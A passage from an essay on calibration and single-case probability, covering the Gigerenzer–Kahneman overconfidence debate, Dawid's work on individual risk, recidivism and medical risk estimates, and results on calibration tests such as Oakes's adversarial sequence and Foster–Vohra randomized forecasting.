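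One theory is that people answer a question like "Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?" with the help of cues. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Among pairs of large West German cities in 1988/89 where only one had a team, the city with the team was bigger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will pick the city with a team, feel about 90% sure, and be right about 90% of the time over all such pairs. But quiz writers like the pairs where the cue fails. "Which is farther north, New York or Rome?" makes a good quiz question because almost everybody gets it wrong (the answer is Rome).

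In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and compared the populations of German cities. The researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 pairs, so nobody could select tricky pairs. A second experiment repeated the city comparison with 97 new students and 21 newly drawn cities. The table gives average confidence and accuracy in percent.

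| Experiment | Questions | Confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General knowledge | 66.7 | 52.9 | +13.8 |
| 1 | Random city pairs | 70.8 | 71.7 | −0.9 |
| 2 | General knowledge | 71.6 | 56.2 | +15.4 |
| 2 | Random city pairs | 78.1 | 75.3 | +2.8 |

Overconfidence nearly vanished on the random pairs. To check whether people are just good at judging city populations, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions that were as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions. The students were about as overconfident on these as on general knowledge, so the subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference. The same thing happens when test makers keep the questions that a model fails, because picking out questions with many mistakes from a calibrated set of answers produces overconfidence.

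The students also had to estimate, after every 50 questions, how many they had got right. On general knowledge, their confidence in individual answers was much too high, but these estimates were on average only about one too low. On the city pairs, their confidence in each answer was about right, but their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by a change of reference class. A question about two cities makes people think of German cities, while "How many did you get right?" makes them think of earlier quizzes, which are usually tricky.

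In the second experiment, the researchers told the students explicitly that, for example, 70% of the answers they marked "70% sure" should be right, but this made little difference. Afterwards, 67 of the 97 students estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100% sure" answers were correct. When interviewers pointed out the conflict, most of them said they had been completely sure of each answer, but knew that some were wrong and couldn't tell which.

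### The replies

Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 with *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They argue that for a field such as geography, politics or baseball, it's far from clear what a representative set of questions would be or how to draw one. They also cite evidence that random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence. Peter Juslin had found no overconfidence with randomly sampled questions, as with the German cities, but his questions were fairly easy. Griffin and Tversky (1992) and Liberman (1996) used slightly harder random pairs and found substantial overconfidence. People are also overconfident when they predict recessions or diagnose patients, where no quiz writer has picked the cases.

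Gigerenzer and colleagues point to evidence on the other side, from a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted basketball games. The games were harder to get right, yet people were less overconfident about them. If difficulty were all that mattered, people would have been more overconfident about the games. Selection is a plausible reason for the difference, because nobody can pick games for being misleading before they are played.

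The theory in *Probabilistic Mental Models* can accommodate the results on harder random pairs because it allows for two sources of overconfidence. The questions may be unrepresentative, or people may have learned incorrectly how reliable their cues are. This makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any overconfidence that remains after random sampling to badly learned cues. The safest reading is that question selection produced much of the overconfidence in the older quiz studies but does not explain all overconfidence.

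The two sides agreed that people judge single answers and totals differently. In a study by May that Kahneman and Tversky cite, psychology students got 72% of the questions right. Their average confidence in their individual answers was 81%, but they estimated that they had got only 63% right overall. Kahneman and Tversky had long distinguished an *inside view*, which looks at the details of one case, from an *outside view*, which treats it as one of many similar cases.

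Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that confidence in one answer is different from the frequency of correct answers over many, so a gap between them breaks no law of probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied with the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that she is 99% confident of a complete recovery. If only 75% of the surgeon's patients recover completely when she is that confident, the patient has good reason to be upset. This seems right about how people use such numbers, even if probability theory permits the gap. But calculating the 75% requires deciding which of the surgeon's patients to count.

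### Should user traffic be the standard?

The obvious candidate for a language model's representative set is the stream of questions that users send. Gopalan and Hu guarantee that treating a calibrated number as the true probability gives the lowest average loss, but the guarantee holds only for the population on which the number is calibrated. So if a company wants to keep its users' total losses from mistakes low, it has to calibrate the model on its users' questions.

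It is difficult to match test questions to the ones users ask. Most user questions don't come with an answer key, and evaluators can only score those with checkable answers, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Users also make typing errors, and Brom and Weigang found that ordinary typing errors were enough to break an accuracy guarantee based on clean text. What users ask also depends on the model, since people will probably bring harder questions to a better one.

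Even a model that is calibrated on a perfect sample of all users' traffic could be badly overconfident on a particular user's questions, such as those about chemistry or in Portuguese. The sample also gives every question the same weight, so a thousand film questions count for more than ten about drug interactions. A developer could instead weight the questions by how much is at stake, but would have to choose those weights too.

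The questions users ask a model are also selected for difficulty, because people rarely ask about something they already know. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave every pair of large German cities the same weight, but outside an experiment hardly anyone wonders whether Hamburg is bigger than Heidelberg.

The right distribution of test questions therefore seems to depend on the decision the model's confidence is meant to guide. A company that automatically sends out answers above some confidence should test the model on its own traffic, and a hospital should test it on the questions its doctors ask. Neither can rely on one overall score from someone else's test, though separate results for each subject and language would be more useful. For a person who asks whether two medicines interact and sees "90%", the most relevant figure is probably the model's accuracy on medical questions it answers with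 that confidence, but that is still an average over questions other people chose.

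## Whether a single case has a probability

A user who sees "90%" beside a medical answer would prefer a fact about that answer to an average, but it isn't obvious that such a fact exists. Doctors face the same difficulty. Suppose 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years, and a doctor tells a patient from that population, "Your risk is 3%." The figure is true of the population, but what it means for the patient depends on what a probability is. Philosophers and statisticians have four main accounts of probability.

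### Four accounts of one patient's 3%

On a *frequency* theory, the 3% is the share of people in the population who have a heart attack, or the limit that share approaches as the number of people grows indefinitely. The theory is very attractive because it makes probabilities public facts, which anyone can estimate by counting. But the patient asked about one person, and in Richard von Mises's version of the theory, a single case has no probability. Dawid (2018) explains in *On Individual Risk* that we may apply the group's frequency to one member if all the cases are "repeated trials of the same phenomenon under identical conditions", which describes coin tosses much better than patients.

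Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that a probability is a *propensity*, a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome. The best argument for this view comes from medical treatment. When doctors say that a statin, a drug that reduces cholesterol, lowers a patient's risk, Fuller (2020) points out in *Epidemiological Evidence* that they mean the drug changes something in the patient, not in anyone's beliefs. The main difficulty is finding out how strong the tendency is. We can't observe it directly, so we count outcomes in similar cases and have to decide which cases are similar. The state of the patient's arteries and everything else relevant may also already determine the outcome, in which case the tendency would be either 0 or 1.

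Propensities also fit awkwardly with the mathematics of probability. If there is a probability of rain on Tuesday given Monday's weather, Bayes's rule yields a probability of Monday's weather given rain on Tuesday. But Tuesday's rain has no tendency to produce Monday's weather. The philosopher Paul Humphreys concluded from this problem, now called Humphreys's paradox, that propensities don't obey the standard rules of probability. Donald Gillies disagrees (Hájek 2023, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*), but his theory assigns propensities to repeatable conditions, which again leaves out the single patient.

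A *personal* probability is a credence, a degree of belief that somebody holds on given information. It is usually measured by the odds at which the person would bet. This account applies to single cases, even unrepeatable ones. Barack Obama, for example, said that when he sent troops to find Osama bin Laden, it was "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. But the account permits too much. If credences only have to obey the probability axioms, you may give a probability of 0.99 to the sun exploding tomorrow, as long as you give 0.01 to its not exploding (Devanesan 2023, *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*). David Lewis's *Principal Principle* adds the sensible restriction that if all you know is that the objective chance of an event is 0.6, your credence should be 0.6. But the principle gives no way to find the chance.

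*Logical* theories say that a probability is the definite degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone believes. That seems right about a criminal investigation, where detectives can be wrong about how strongly their evidence points to a suspect. But the degree is hard to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates Rudolf Carnap's method with three individuals, each of whom may or may not have a property $F$, which gives eight possible combinations. Carnap gave a weight of 1/4 to each possible number of $F$s (none, one, two or three) and divided each weight equally among the combinations with that number. The probability that the third individual has $F$ is then 1/2 at the start, and rises to 2/3 once we learn that the first one has it.

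If Carnap had given the eight combinations equal weights, the answer would have stayed at 1/2 whatever we learned about the others. So the weights decide how much we learn from experience, and logic doesn't supply them. Carnap later allowed a whole range of methods. If $s_j$ of the first $s$ individuals are of type $j$, out of $k$ possible types, the probability that the next one is of type $j$ is

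$$\frac{s_j+\lambda/k}{s+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is any positive number. Suppose a bag holds balls of three colours and 8 of the first 10 drawn are red. With $\lambda=3$ the next ball has a 69% probability of being red, and with $\lambda=30$ it has 45%. Defenders of *evidential* probability drop the claim that these relations belong to logic but keep the claim that they are objective. They still have to explain where the numbers come from.

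### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 connects personal probabilities, which belong to individual cases, with frequencies, which belong to groups. For example, you might be about to see a series of coin tosses, with $X_i=1$ if toss $i$ lands heads and 0 otherwise. The theorem requires only that the tosses be *exchangeable* for you, meaning that rearranging a sequence of results never changes the probability you give it. You would then give HHTTHTH the same probability as HTHHTHT, since both contain four heads and three tails. The tosses wouldn't be exchangeable for you if you thought that the coin was wearing out and becoming more likely to land heads.

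De Finetti proved that if you regard an endless series as exchangeable, your probabilities must have the form

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $k$ is the number of heads among the $n$ results and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. In words, you must bet exactly like someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias $p$, with $\mu$ describing their uncertainty about it, and who treats the tosses as independent once $p$ is known. You must also be certain that the proportion of heads will settle down to some limit, and that limit is $p$. If you could learn it, it would become your probability for each single toss.

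Suppose you consider every value of $p$ equally likely. Then every sequence of four heads and three tails, such as HHTTHTH, has a probability of 1/280. Your probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, your probability of heads on the next toss is 76/102, or about 0.75.

The theorem gives a believer in personal probability good reason to apply a group's frequency to one of its members, even if the members differ. Dawid takes the example of a large number of students sitting an exam. They differ in ability, but if you can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones, you can regard their results as exchangeable and use the overall failure rate as your probability that any one of them will fail. Once you learn that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, you can no longer use that rate as your probability for him, although it is still a fact about the group.

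### Karl's statistics exam

Now suppose the students sit many exams, and you can't tell the students apart by ability or the exams by difficulty. You want the probability that Karl will fail Statistics. Dawid describes three frequencies you could use, and the table illustrates them with invented figures.

| Long-run frequency | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Karl in all his other exams | 10% |
| All the other students in Statistics | 40% |
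| Karl in repeated attempts at Statistics | 25% |

Your probability should be 10% if that figure is all you have learned, because you regard Statistics as exchangeable with Karl's other exams. It should be 40% if you have learned only that figure, because you regard Karl as exchangeable with the other students. If you have the results of every student in every exam, neither figure is good enough, because you can work out both how able Karl is and how hard Statistics is. A mathematical theory exists for combining such results, but Dawid warns that it is very hard to apply.

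The third frequency, 25%, looks more like Karl's real risk than the other two figures, which seem to be rough approximations to it. If Karl can resit Statistics as often as he likes, and you regard these attempts as exchangeable, the proportion he fails will settle at some value. Once you know that value, no further facts about other students or exams would change your probability.

### An urn that creates its own frequency

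Dawid's objection to this conclusion uses an urn with, at first, one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red stands for a pass and green for a fail, so each pass makes further passes more likely, as might happen if Karl gained confidence from passing and lost it from failing.

The draws clearly influence one another, yet they are exchangeable. The probability of red, red, green is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of green, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. De Finetti's theorem therefore applies, and the proportion of red draws will settle at some limit $p$. Before the first draw, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. (These are also Carnap's numbers: the probability that the second ball is red, given that the first was, is 2/3.)

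But nothing about the urn at the start corresponds to $p$. If we set up two identical urns, one might settle at 90% red and the other at 20%, only because different balls happened to be drawn early. The sensible probability of red on the first draw is 1/2 for both. An observer who saw only the results might suppose that the urns had been different from the start. No record of draws could rule this out, because coins with fixed biases, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, would produce each sequence with the same probability as the urns do.

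So even an endless record of Karl's attempts at Statistics might show only how his confidence happened to develop, not a risk that he had when he first sat down. Someone betting only on the first draw needn't choose between the two numbers, since the average of the possible values of $p$ is also 1/2. For Karl, though, there are no balls to count, so the 1/2 would come from the bettor's own model of him, which another person need not share.

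### Does more information lead to a "deep" risk?

Perhaps the different frequencies would agree if we took enough into account. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next year. We could start with the death rate for men of Sam's age, then look only at those who smoke as much as he does, then add diet, exercise and so on. If the rate eventually stopped changing, we could call the final value Sam's *deep* risk, the risk given everything there is to know about him.

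Dawid sees no good reason to expect this, and the evidence would be hard to get, because the group that matches Sam shrinks to Sam alone as we add details. Even if we could know everything, the rate might not settle at a useful value. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin, the table and the air, a coin toss might become perfectly predictable, apart from any quantum effects, and its deep probability would then be 0 or 1.

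Dawid has some sympathy with the reply that nobody meant information quite that detailed. Perhaps the probability of heads does stay near 1/2 given all the facts we would normally consider appropriate. But then someone has to decide which facts are appropriate, and the deep risk was supposed to solve that problem. A coin is also an unusually favourable example, since ordinary facts about a toss barely affect our predictions, while ordinary facts about Sam affect them a great deal.

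Dawid ends up with a personal view of probability. To assess whether a prisoner will be violent if released, Dawid would use everything known about the prisoner and about other people, and settle on odds for a bet. Others can't compare such forecasts with the true individual risks, because Dawid writes that "there are no such things", but they can check many forecasts against what happens.

### Error margins for one offender

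This question has practical consequences in courts, which sometimes consult statistical instruments when deciding on bail, sentences or parole. One, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. Its developers followed 618 violent offenders for up to ten years after release, and 192 of them committed another violent act. In the fifth category, 41 out of 116 did, or 35%.

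Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, stress that people use such instruments to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, and ask how precise the estimates are for an individual. In the article that began the dispute, they had calculated two 95% confidence intervals for each category. For the fifth category, the interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual member. They concluded that for individuals the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless".

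The second interval comes from a standard formula, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, with the sample size set to one. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) shows what this involves for a category in which 13% reoffended.

| People in sample | Reoffenders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 12.8% to 13.2% |
| 107 | 14 | 8% to 21% |
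| 10 | 1.3 | 3% to 44% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0% to 84% |

Only the second row comes from real data. The first could be real, but the last two couldn't, because the number of people who reoffend can't be a fraction such as 0.13. More importantly, the formula always estimates the group's rate, even from a sample of one. A smaller sample gives a worse estimate of that same rate.

Hart and colleagues' own example shows the mistake. A player wins if a card drawn from an ordinary pack isn't a diamond. The chance of winning is exactly 75%, but with a sample size of one their method gives an interval of 12% to 99%. The player is uncertain only about whether this particular card will win, and an interval doesn't describe that uncertainty usefully because the only possible results are a win and a loss.

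Imrey and Dawid go further and argue that no valid interval for an individual's own risk can come from data of this kind. They compare two populations. In one, every offender has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of offenders are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If we pick two people at random, the probabilities that two, one or none of them reoffend are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 in both populations. Larger samples don't help, because any set of results has the same probability in both populations, so we can't tell them apart as long as we see only one outcome per person.

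Repeated observations of the same people can distinguish fixed fates from a risk that everyone shares. If fates are fixed, five observations of one person will all agree. If everyone has a 60% risk each time, all five will agree for only about 9% of people. Repeated observations also make it realistic to estimate an individual's risk of migraines or epileptic seizures, but this assumes that the risk stays the same from one observation to the next. Dawid mentions evidence that each new offence makes further offences more likely, in which case a criminal record may behave more like the urn than like a coin.

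Imrey and Dawid are clearly right about the statistics. They call the 35% an *individualized* risk, meaning the rate among people who share certain characteristics with the offender, and more data can make that estimate as precise as we like. But their argument also confirms part of what worried Hart and colleagues, because the data contain no information about how far the risks of people in the fifth category differ from 35%. Imrey and Dawid reply that courts don't need this information to reduce violence, since detaining people from high-risk groups and releasing people from low-risk groups will reduce it on the whole. That's a good argument for a society that makes thousands of these decisions, but a weaker answer to a prisoner who claims to be one of the harmless members of a high-risk group. Imrey and Dawid also accept that some objections to relying on the instruments are legitimate,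 including that two instruments may classify the same person differently.

### Fuller and Devanesan on a patient's risk

The same disagreement exists in medicine. In Fuller's example, 3 in 100 people have a heart attack within ten years without a statin, and 2 in 100 have one with it. Doctors often tell each patient that the drug will lower their risk from 3% to 2%. Fuller thinks this treats the risk as a propensity, and objects that medical studies don't measure propensities. If we find that three faces of a 100-sided die are grey, we learn something about the die itself. A study is more like counting the balls in an urn. If three of 100 balls are grey and we draw one without looking, the 3% doesn't describe the physical make-up of that ball.

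Applying the average to everyone could also mislead. Heart attack and stroke rates range from under 1% to over 50% in common groups of patients, so individual propensities, if they exist, probably vary widely too. The fall from 3% to 2% could mean that the drug prevented one heart attack per 100 people and caused none, or that it prevented three and caused two.

Fuller therefore proposes reading the 3% as a rational credence, meaning how strongly a doctor should expect a heart attack given the study and no other evidence about the patient. The benefit of the drug is then the difference between the credence for a patient who takes it and the credence for a patient who doesn't. Variation among patients no longer makes the number wrong, because the number represents the doctor's ignorance of where this patient falls within that variation.

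In a published reply, Devanesan argues that this renames the problem without solving it, because a doctor whose patient is an athlete with diabetes still faces the reference class problem. Devanesan adds that evidence should guide our credences because it informs us about propensities, so the main task is to build causal models that estimate the individual's propensity.

Devanesan is right that Fuller's proposal doesn't specify which number to use when the evidence conflicts. But Fuller was mainly asking what the number means, and admits that a credence set to a population's rate still reflects the population more than the person. Devanesan's own position has a difficulty too, because someone who builds a causal model must decide which causes to include. If each patient has only one outcome, we can't tell from the data whether patients who look the same in the model have the same propensity.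 Devanesan also claims that no credence is rational when we don't know how two relevant causes interact. This seems too strict, because the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

### Höltgen's account of probability as prediction

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of a *prediction method* and gives up the search for the individual's true probability. Someone reduces a situation to a simplified description $x$, then applies a rule that turns $x$ and an event $A$ into a number $p(x,A)$. For example, a weather service measures temperature and pressure and runs a computer model, while a gambler considers only the symmetry of an eight-sided die and arrives at 1/8 for each face.

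Even casino odds depend on the method. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds. Höltgen thinks such odds look objective only because most further information doesn't help us improve on them.

What makes predictions useful is a form of calibration. For a finite set of $d$ events, the predictions should add up to the number that happen:

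$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i=\sum_{i=1}^{d}y_i.$$

Suppose you lose 1 unit of happiness by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one. You should then take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts for those days add up to the number of them that are wet, and the same is true for the remaining days, you can work out your total loss in advance without knowing which days will be wet. This doesn't require any day to have a true probability of rain.

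Höltgen then says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so we should choose one that is likely to be calibrated on the sets we care about. This solves half of the problem, because if probabilities come from methods, we have no reason to expect one correct number for each person or to be puzzled when two methods disagree. Hájek reached a similar result by making all probabilities conditional, but Höltgen points out that a description alone doesn't determine the probability, since two insurers could describe a customer the same way and use different mortality tables.

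We still have to decide which number to use. In the rodeo example, a method based on former scouts gives a 10% probability that Alfred didn't pay, and a method based on Canadians gives 33%. Each is calibrated on its own group. Höltgen advises choosing according to the set we care about, but a court judging Alfred cares about him rather than about scouts or Canadians. For a set containing only Alfred, the predicted and actual numbers of non-payers match only if the method gives 0 or 1, whichever is correct.

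Höltgen recognises that single decisions are harder and offers a partial answer, which is that a method's good record gives us some reason, though perhaps a weak one, to rely on its next prediction. That seems true, but both methods have good records, each in its own group, so we have a reason to accept 10% and a reason to accept 33%. Choosing between the records is the old problem of choosing a reference class. Höltgen's advice works much better for an insurer or a weather service, which makes many similar decisions and can specify which total it wants to predict.

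In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she had had both breasts removed because her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure probably came from statistics on women with a similar genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she could rightly call it her own risk, as long as we remember that it depends on a model, but also accepts that nobody can count on calibration over a few decisions this serious. If a second doctor with an equally good record had told her 60%, Höltgen's principle would have let her choose between the two figures only by deciding which other women's cases were relevant to her own.

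## How far long-run frequencies constrain individual forecasts

Both of Jolie's doctors would have started from figures about groups of women and applied them to her. Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting from probabilities that a forecaster has already given to every individual. The forecaster may have used any method, and the individuals may differ by any amount. Dawid asks how well these probabilities must match what happens, and how much freedom that leaves in choosing each one.

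Weather forecasting is the usual example. Each evening, a forecaster announces a probability $p_i$ that it will rain on day $i$. The next day we see the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

### Four tests of a forecaster

Dawid describes four tests of increasing strictness. In each one, we select some of the days and compare the average forecast on those days with the fraction that were wet. Let $\xi_i=1$ if we select day $i$ and 0 if we don't. The forecaster passes if

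$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\,(y_i-p_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i}\to 0$$

as the number of selected days grows without limit. We have to decide whether to select a day before we know its weather. Otherwise we could pick out only the dry days, and almost every forecaster would fail.

Consider a town where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. The table shows how four forecasters do there.

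| Forecast | All days | Days with the same forecast | Odd-numbered days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Same weather as yesterday | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Always right | Passes | Passes | Passes |

*Overall calibration* requires the average forecast across all days to match the overall frequency of rain. If rainy and dry days alternate, this rules out a forecaster who always says 70%, since it rains only half the time. But a forecaster who expects each day to repeat the last one passes despite being wrong every day, because half of these forecasts are 100% and half are 0%, so they average 50%.

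*Probability calibration* compares each forecast with how often it rained on the days that received that forecast, as in the usual definition of calibration. The forecaster who predicts that each day will repeat the previous day's weather now fails, because it never rains on the days with a forecast of 100%, but a forecaster who always says 50% still passes.

*Subset calibration* requires forecasts to match the observed frequencies on any set of days we choose without looking at the weather. If we choose the odd-numbered days, the forecaster who always says 50% fails, because all of those days are wet.

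Suppose the town's pattern is less regular, and on about one day in thirty, at random, the weather repeats instead of switching. The odd-numbered days will be wet for a while and then dry for a while. Any endless set of days we choose in advance will almost certainly turn out half wet, so always forecasting 50% passes again. But if we select the days that follow a dry day, about 97% of them are wet.

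*Information-based calibration* allows selections like this one. A selection rule may use only the forecaster's *information base*, the facts about each case that the forecasts are allowed to use. The forecaster has to pass for every such rule that a computer program could carry out. If we allowed every mathematically possible rule, one of them would happen to pick out exactly the wet days. In the irregular town, a forecaster who knows only the past weather can pass by saying 97% after a dry day and 3% after a wet one.

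### Why a coherent forecaster expects to pass

These tests would be unfair if good forecasters could expect to fail them. Dawid proved in 1982 that *coherent* forecasters are certain they will pass. Coherent forecasters take all their probabilities from a single consistent set of beliefs, which they update as they learn.

The proof relies on the forecaster's own view of the errors. Given everything the forecaster knows the evening before, the expected value of $y_i-p_i$ is zero, so past errors give no clue to the direction of the next one. Divide the error on the $n$th selected day by $n$ and add up the results. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the expected square of this total never exceeds

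$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1{2^2}+\tfrac1{3^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}\approx 0.41.$$

A running total of this kind, called a martingale, converges with probability one if its expected square stays bounded. This implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

Coherent forecasters who fail a test have therefore seen something they were certain wouldn't happen, which discredits their whole set of probabilities. But Dawid also found the theorem troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible one would rule out being so. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which you gave 30%. If you are coherent, you can't lower your next 30% to 20%, reasonable as that seems, because your 30% should already take that record into account.

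In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane points out that coherence requires little. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, but in most places will soon be proved wrong. So the theorem describes what forecasters must believe about their own calibration, but doesn't guarantee that they will be calibrated.

### Two successful forecasters must converge

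Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that the strictest test leaves surprisingly little freedom. Suppose two forecasters use the same information base and both pass every information-based test. If their forecasts for day $i$ are $p_i$ and $q_i$, then

$$p_i-q_i\to 0.$$

To see why, suppose that $p_i$ were at least 0.1 higher than $q_i$ on infinitely many days. Anyone with the shared information could work out both forecasts in advance and select those days. On those days, the average of the $p_i$ would be at least 0.1 higher than the average of the $q_i$. But both averages have to match the same fraction of wet days, so they can't differ by 0.1. The same argument works for any gap in either direction.

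This looks like a solution to the problem of the single case. We don't have to choose a reference class, because the forecasts must match the frequencies in every class that the information base lets us define. If there were an endless supply of rodeo spectators, the forecasts would have to match the frequencies among scouts, Canadians and Canadian scouts all at once. The cases don't have to be exchangeable or resemble repeated coin tosses. Each individual still gets a separate number, and all successful forecasters eventually agree on it. Dawid proposed treating these agreed values as objectively correct, so that even a personal probability could be right or wrong.

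### What the theorem leaves open

The values that forecasters agree on depend on what they know. Suppose they know only which of the nine risk categories a violent offender is in, and the long-run rate in the fifth category is 35%. To pass every test, they must eventually give everyone in that category a probability of 35%. Forecasters who also know each offender's age and employment will probably settle on different numbers.

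As with predictors A and B, the two sets of forecasts are consistent, and the more detailed ones will average 35% in the fifth category. This would be true even if complete information made every outcome predictable and the most detailed forecasts were all 0% or 100%. The 35% would still be correct for someone who knew only the category.

We therefore have to choose an information base, much as we had to choose a reference class. Dawid points out that more detailed information makes it harder to produce forecasts that pass the tests, even though using everything we know seems best. A court might do better to use a few simple characteristics, and the law could specify which ones. A prisoner could then appeal by arguing that the law had left out something important about him.

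A more serious limitation for a single case is that the agreement holds only in the limit. If a forecaster passes every test and we replace the first million forecasts with 99%, the sum of the errors over any endless selection of days changes by at most a million. The effect on the average shrinks to nothing as the number of days grows, so the altered forecasts pass every test too. Changing every thousandth forecast forever could make the forecaster fail, because we could select exactly those days. But we can change any finite number of forecasts however we like, including tomorrow's. Likewise, even if a language model passed every such test, its confidence in its answer to question 17 could be anything from 0 to 1.

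Dawid accepts that the theorem doesn't give any individual a definite risk. Like Höltgen, he still thinks a good record justifies some limited confidence about the next case. The theorem doesn't cover the next case, and he supports this view only by an informal analogy with it.

The theorem also requires the cases to form a single sequence. Days have a natural order, but when many students sit and resit exams, we could order the results in many ways. Dawid warns that different orders could lead to conflicting requirements.

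### A sequence that defeats any given method

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no method of forecasting from past outcomes is calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes imagined weather in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. Dawid published a simpler proof in a comment on the article, though later writers often credit it to Oakes.

Take any method that turns the past weather into a definite forecast. Imagine an opponent who knows the method, controls the weather and follows the rule

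$$y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_i<\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } p_i\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

It rains on every day with a forecast below one half, so the average forecast on those days is too low by more than 0.5. It never rains on the other days, so the average forecast there is too high by at least 0.5. At least one of these groups contains infinitely many days, and its average error never falls below 0.5. We can assign each day to its group the evening before, using only the forecast, so the test is fair.

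For example, a forecaster who starts out thinking every long-run rate of rain equally likely will give rain a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ wet days out of $n$. The first forecast is 1/2, so the opponent keeps the day dry. The next is 1/3, so the opponent makes it rain. The next four forecasts are 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the weather is dry, wet, dry, wet. The forecaster is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but it rains every second day, always when the forecast is below one half and never otherwise.

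Another forecaster could predict this weather perfectly by noticing the pattern. But that method would do badly on some other sequence of weather, so no method works for every sequence.

### Forecasting by chance

The opponent needs to know whether the forecast will be above or below one half. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that forecasters can still be calibrated in the long run if they choose their forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the method and all the past forecasts, but must choose tomorrow's weather without seeing the number the forecaster draws.

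Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each evening to decide between 45% and 55%. If the opponent makes it rain on half the days, it will rain on about half the days with each forecast, so both forecasts are wrong by only five percentage points. If it rains more often, the forecaster can switch to a higher pair. A smaller gap between the two forecasts makes the error smaller.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) prove the general result by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent has to announce a plan in advance, including the chances of any random choices, the forecaster can work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point and be almost perfectly calibrated over a long period. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Since the forecaster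 can do this well against every announced plan, the theorem implies that some randomized method does equally well without any announcement.

The guarantee weakens slightly when forecasters round their numbers. V'yugin (2008) proved in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that if a forecaster always uses steps of size $\Delta$, the error will keep returning to at least $\Delta/4$ under some sequence of weather. With steps of one percentage point, that is only a quarter of a point. Mathematicians are still working out how fast the error can shrink. Dai and Fishelson (2026) showed in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* that the total error over $T$ forecasts can be kept from growing faster than about $T^{0.663}$, a slight improvement on the $T^{2/3}$ bound from 1998.

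### Passing without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's method works without any knowledge of meteorology. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple example of how this is possible. A forecaster predicts 0 on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome each day. The forecasts for $N$ days are $0, y_1, y_2,\dots,y_{N-1}$, so their sum differs from the number of wet days by $y_N$, which is at most 1. This forecaster passes the overall test in any weather, including in the town where the forecasts are wrong every day. More advanced methods also choose each forecast to correct past errors, and can pass much harder tests.

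Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra's *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003) extends the result to any list of selection rules that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it covers every rule a computer could carry out. Foster and Vohra also describe a more general theorem by Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost always pass it, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can almost always pass it too.

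Passing such a test is therefore not enough to show knowledge, because it shows only that the forecasts fit past outcomes, and a knowledgeable forecaster's probabilities should also fit future ones.

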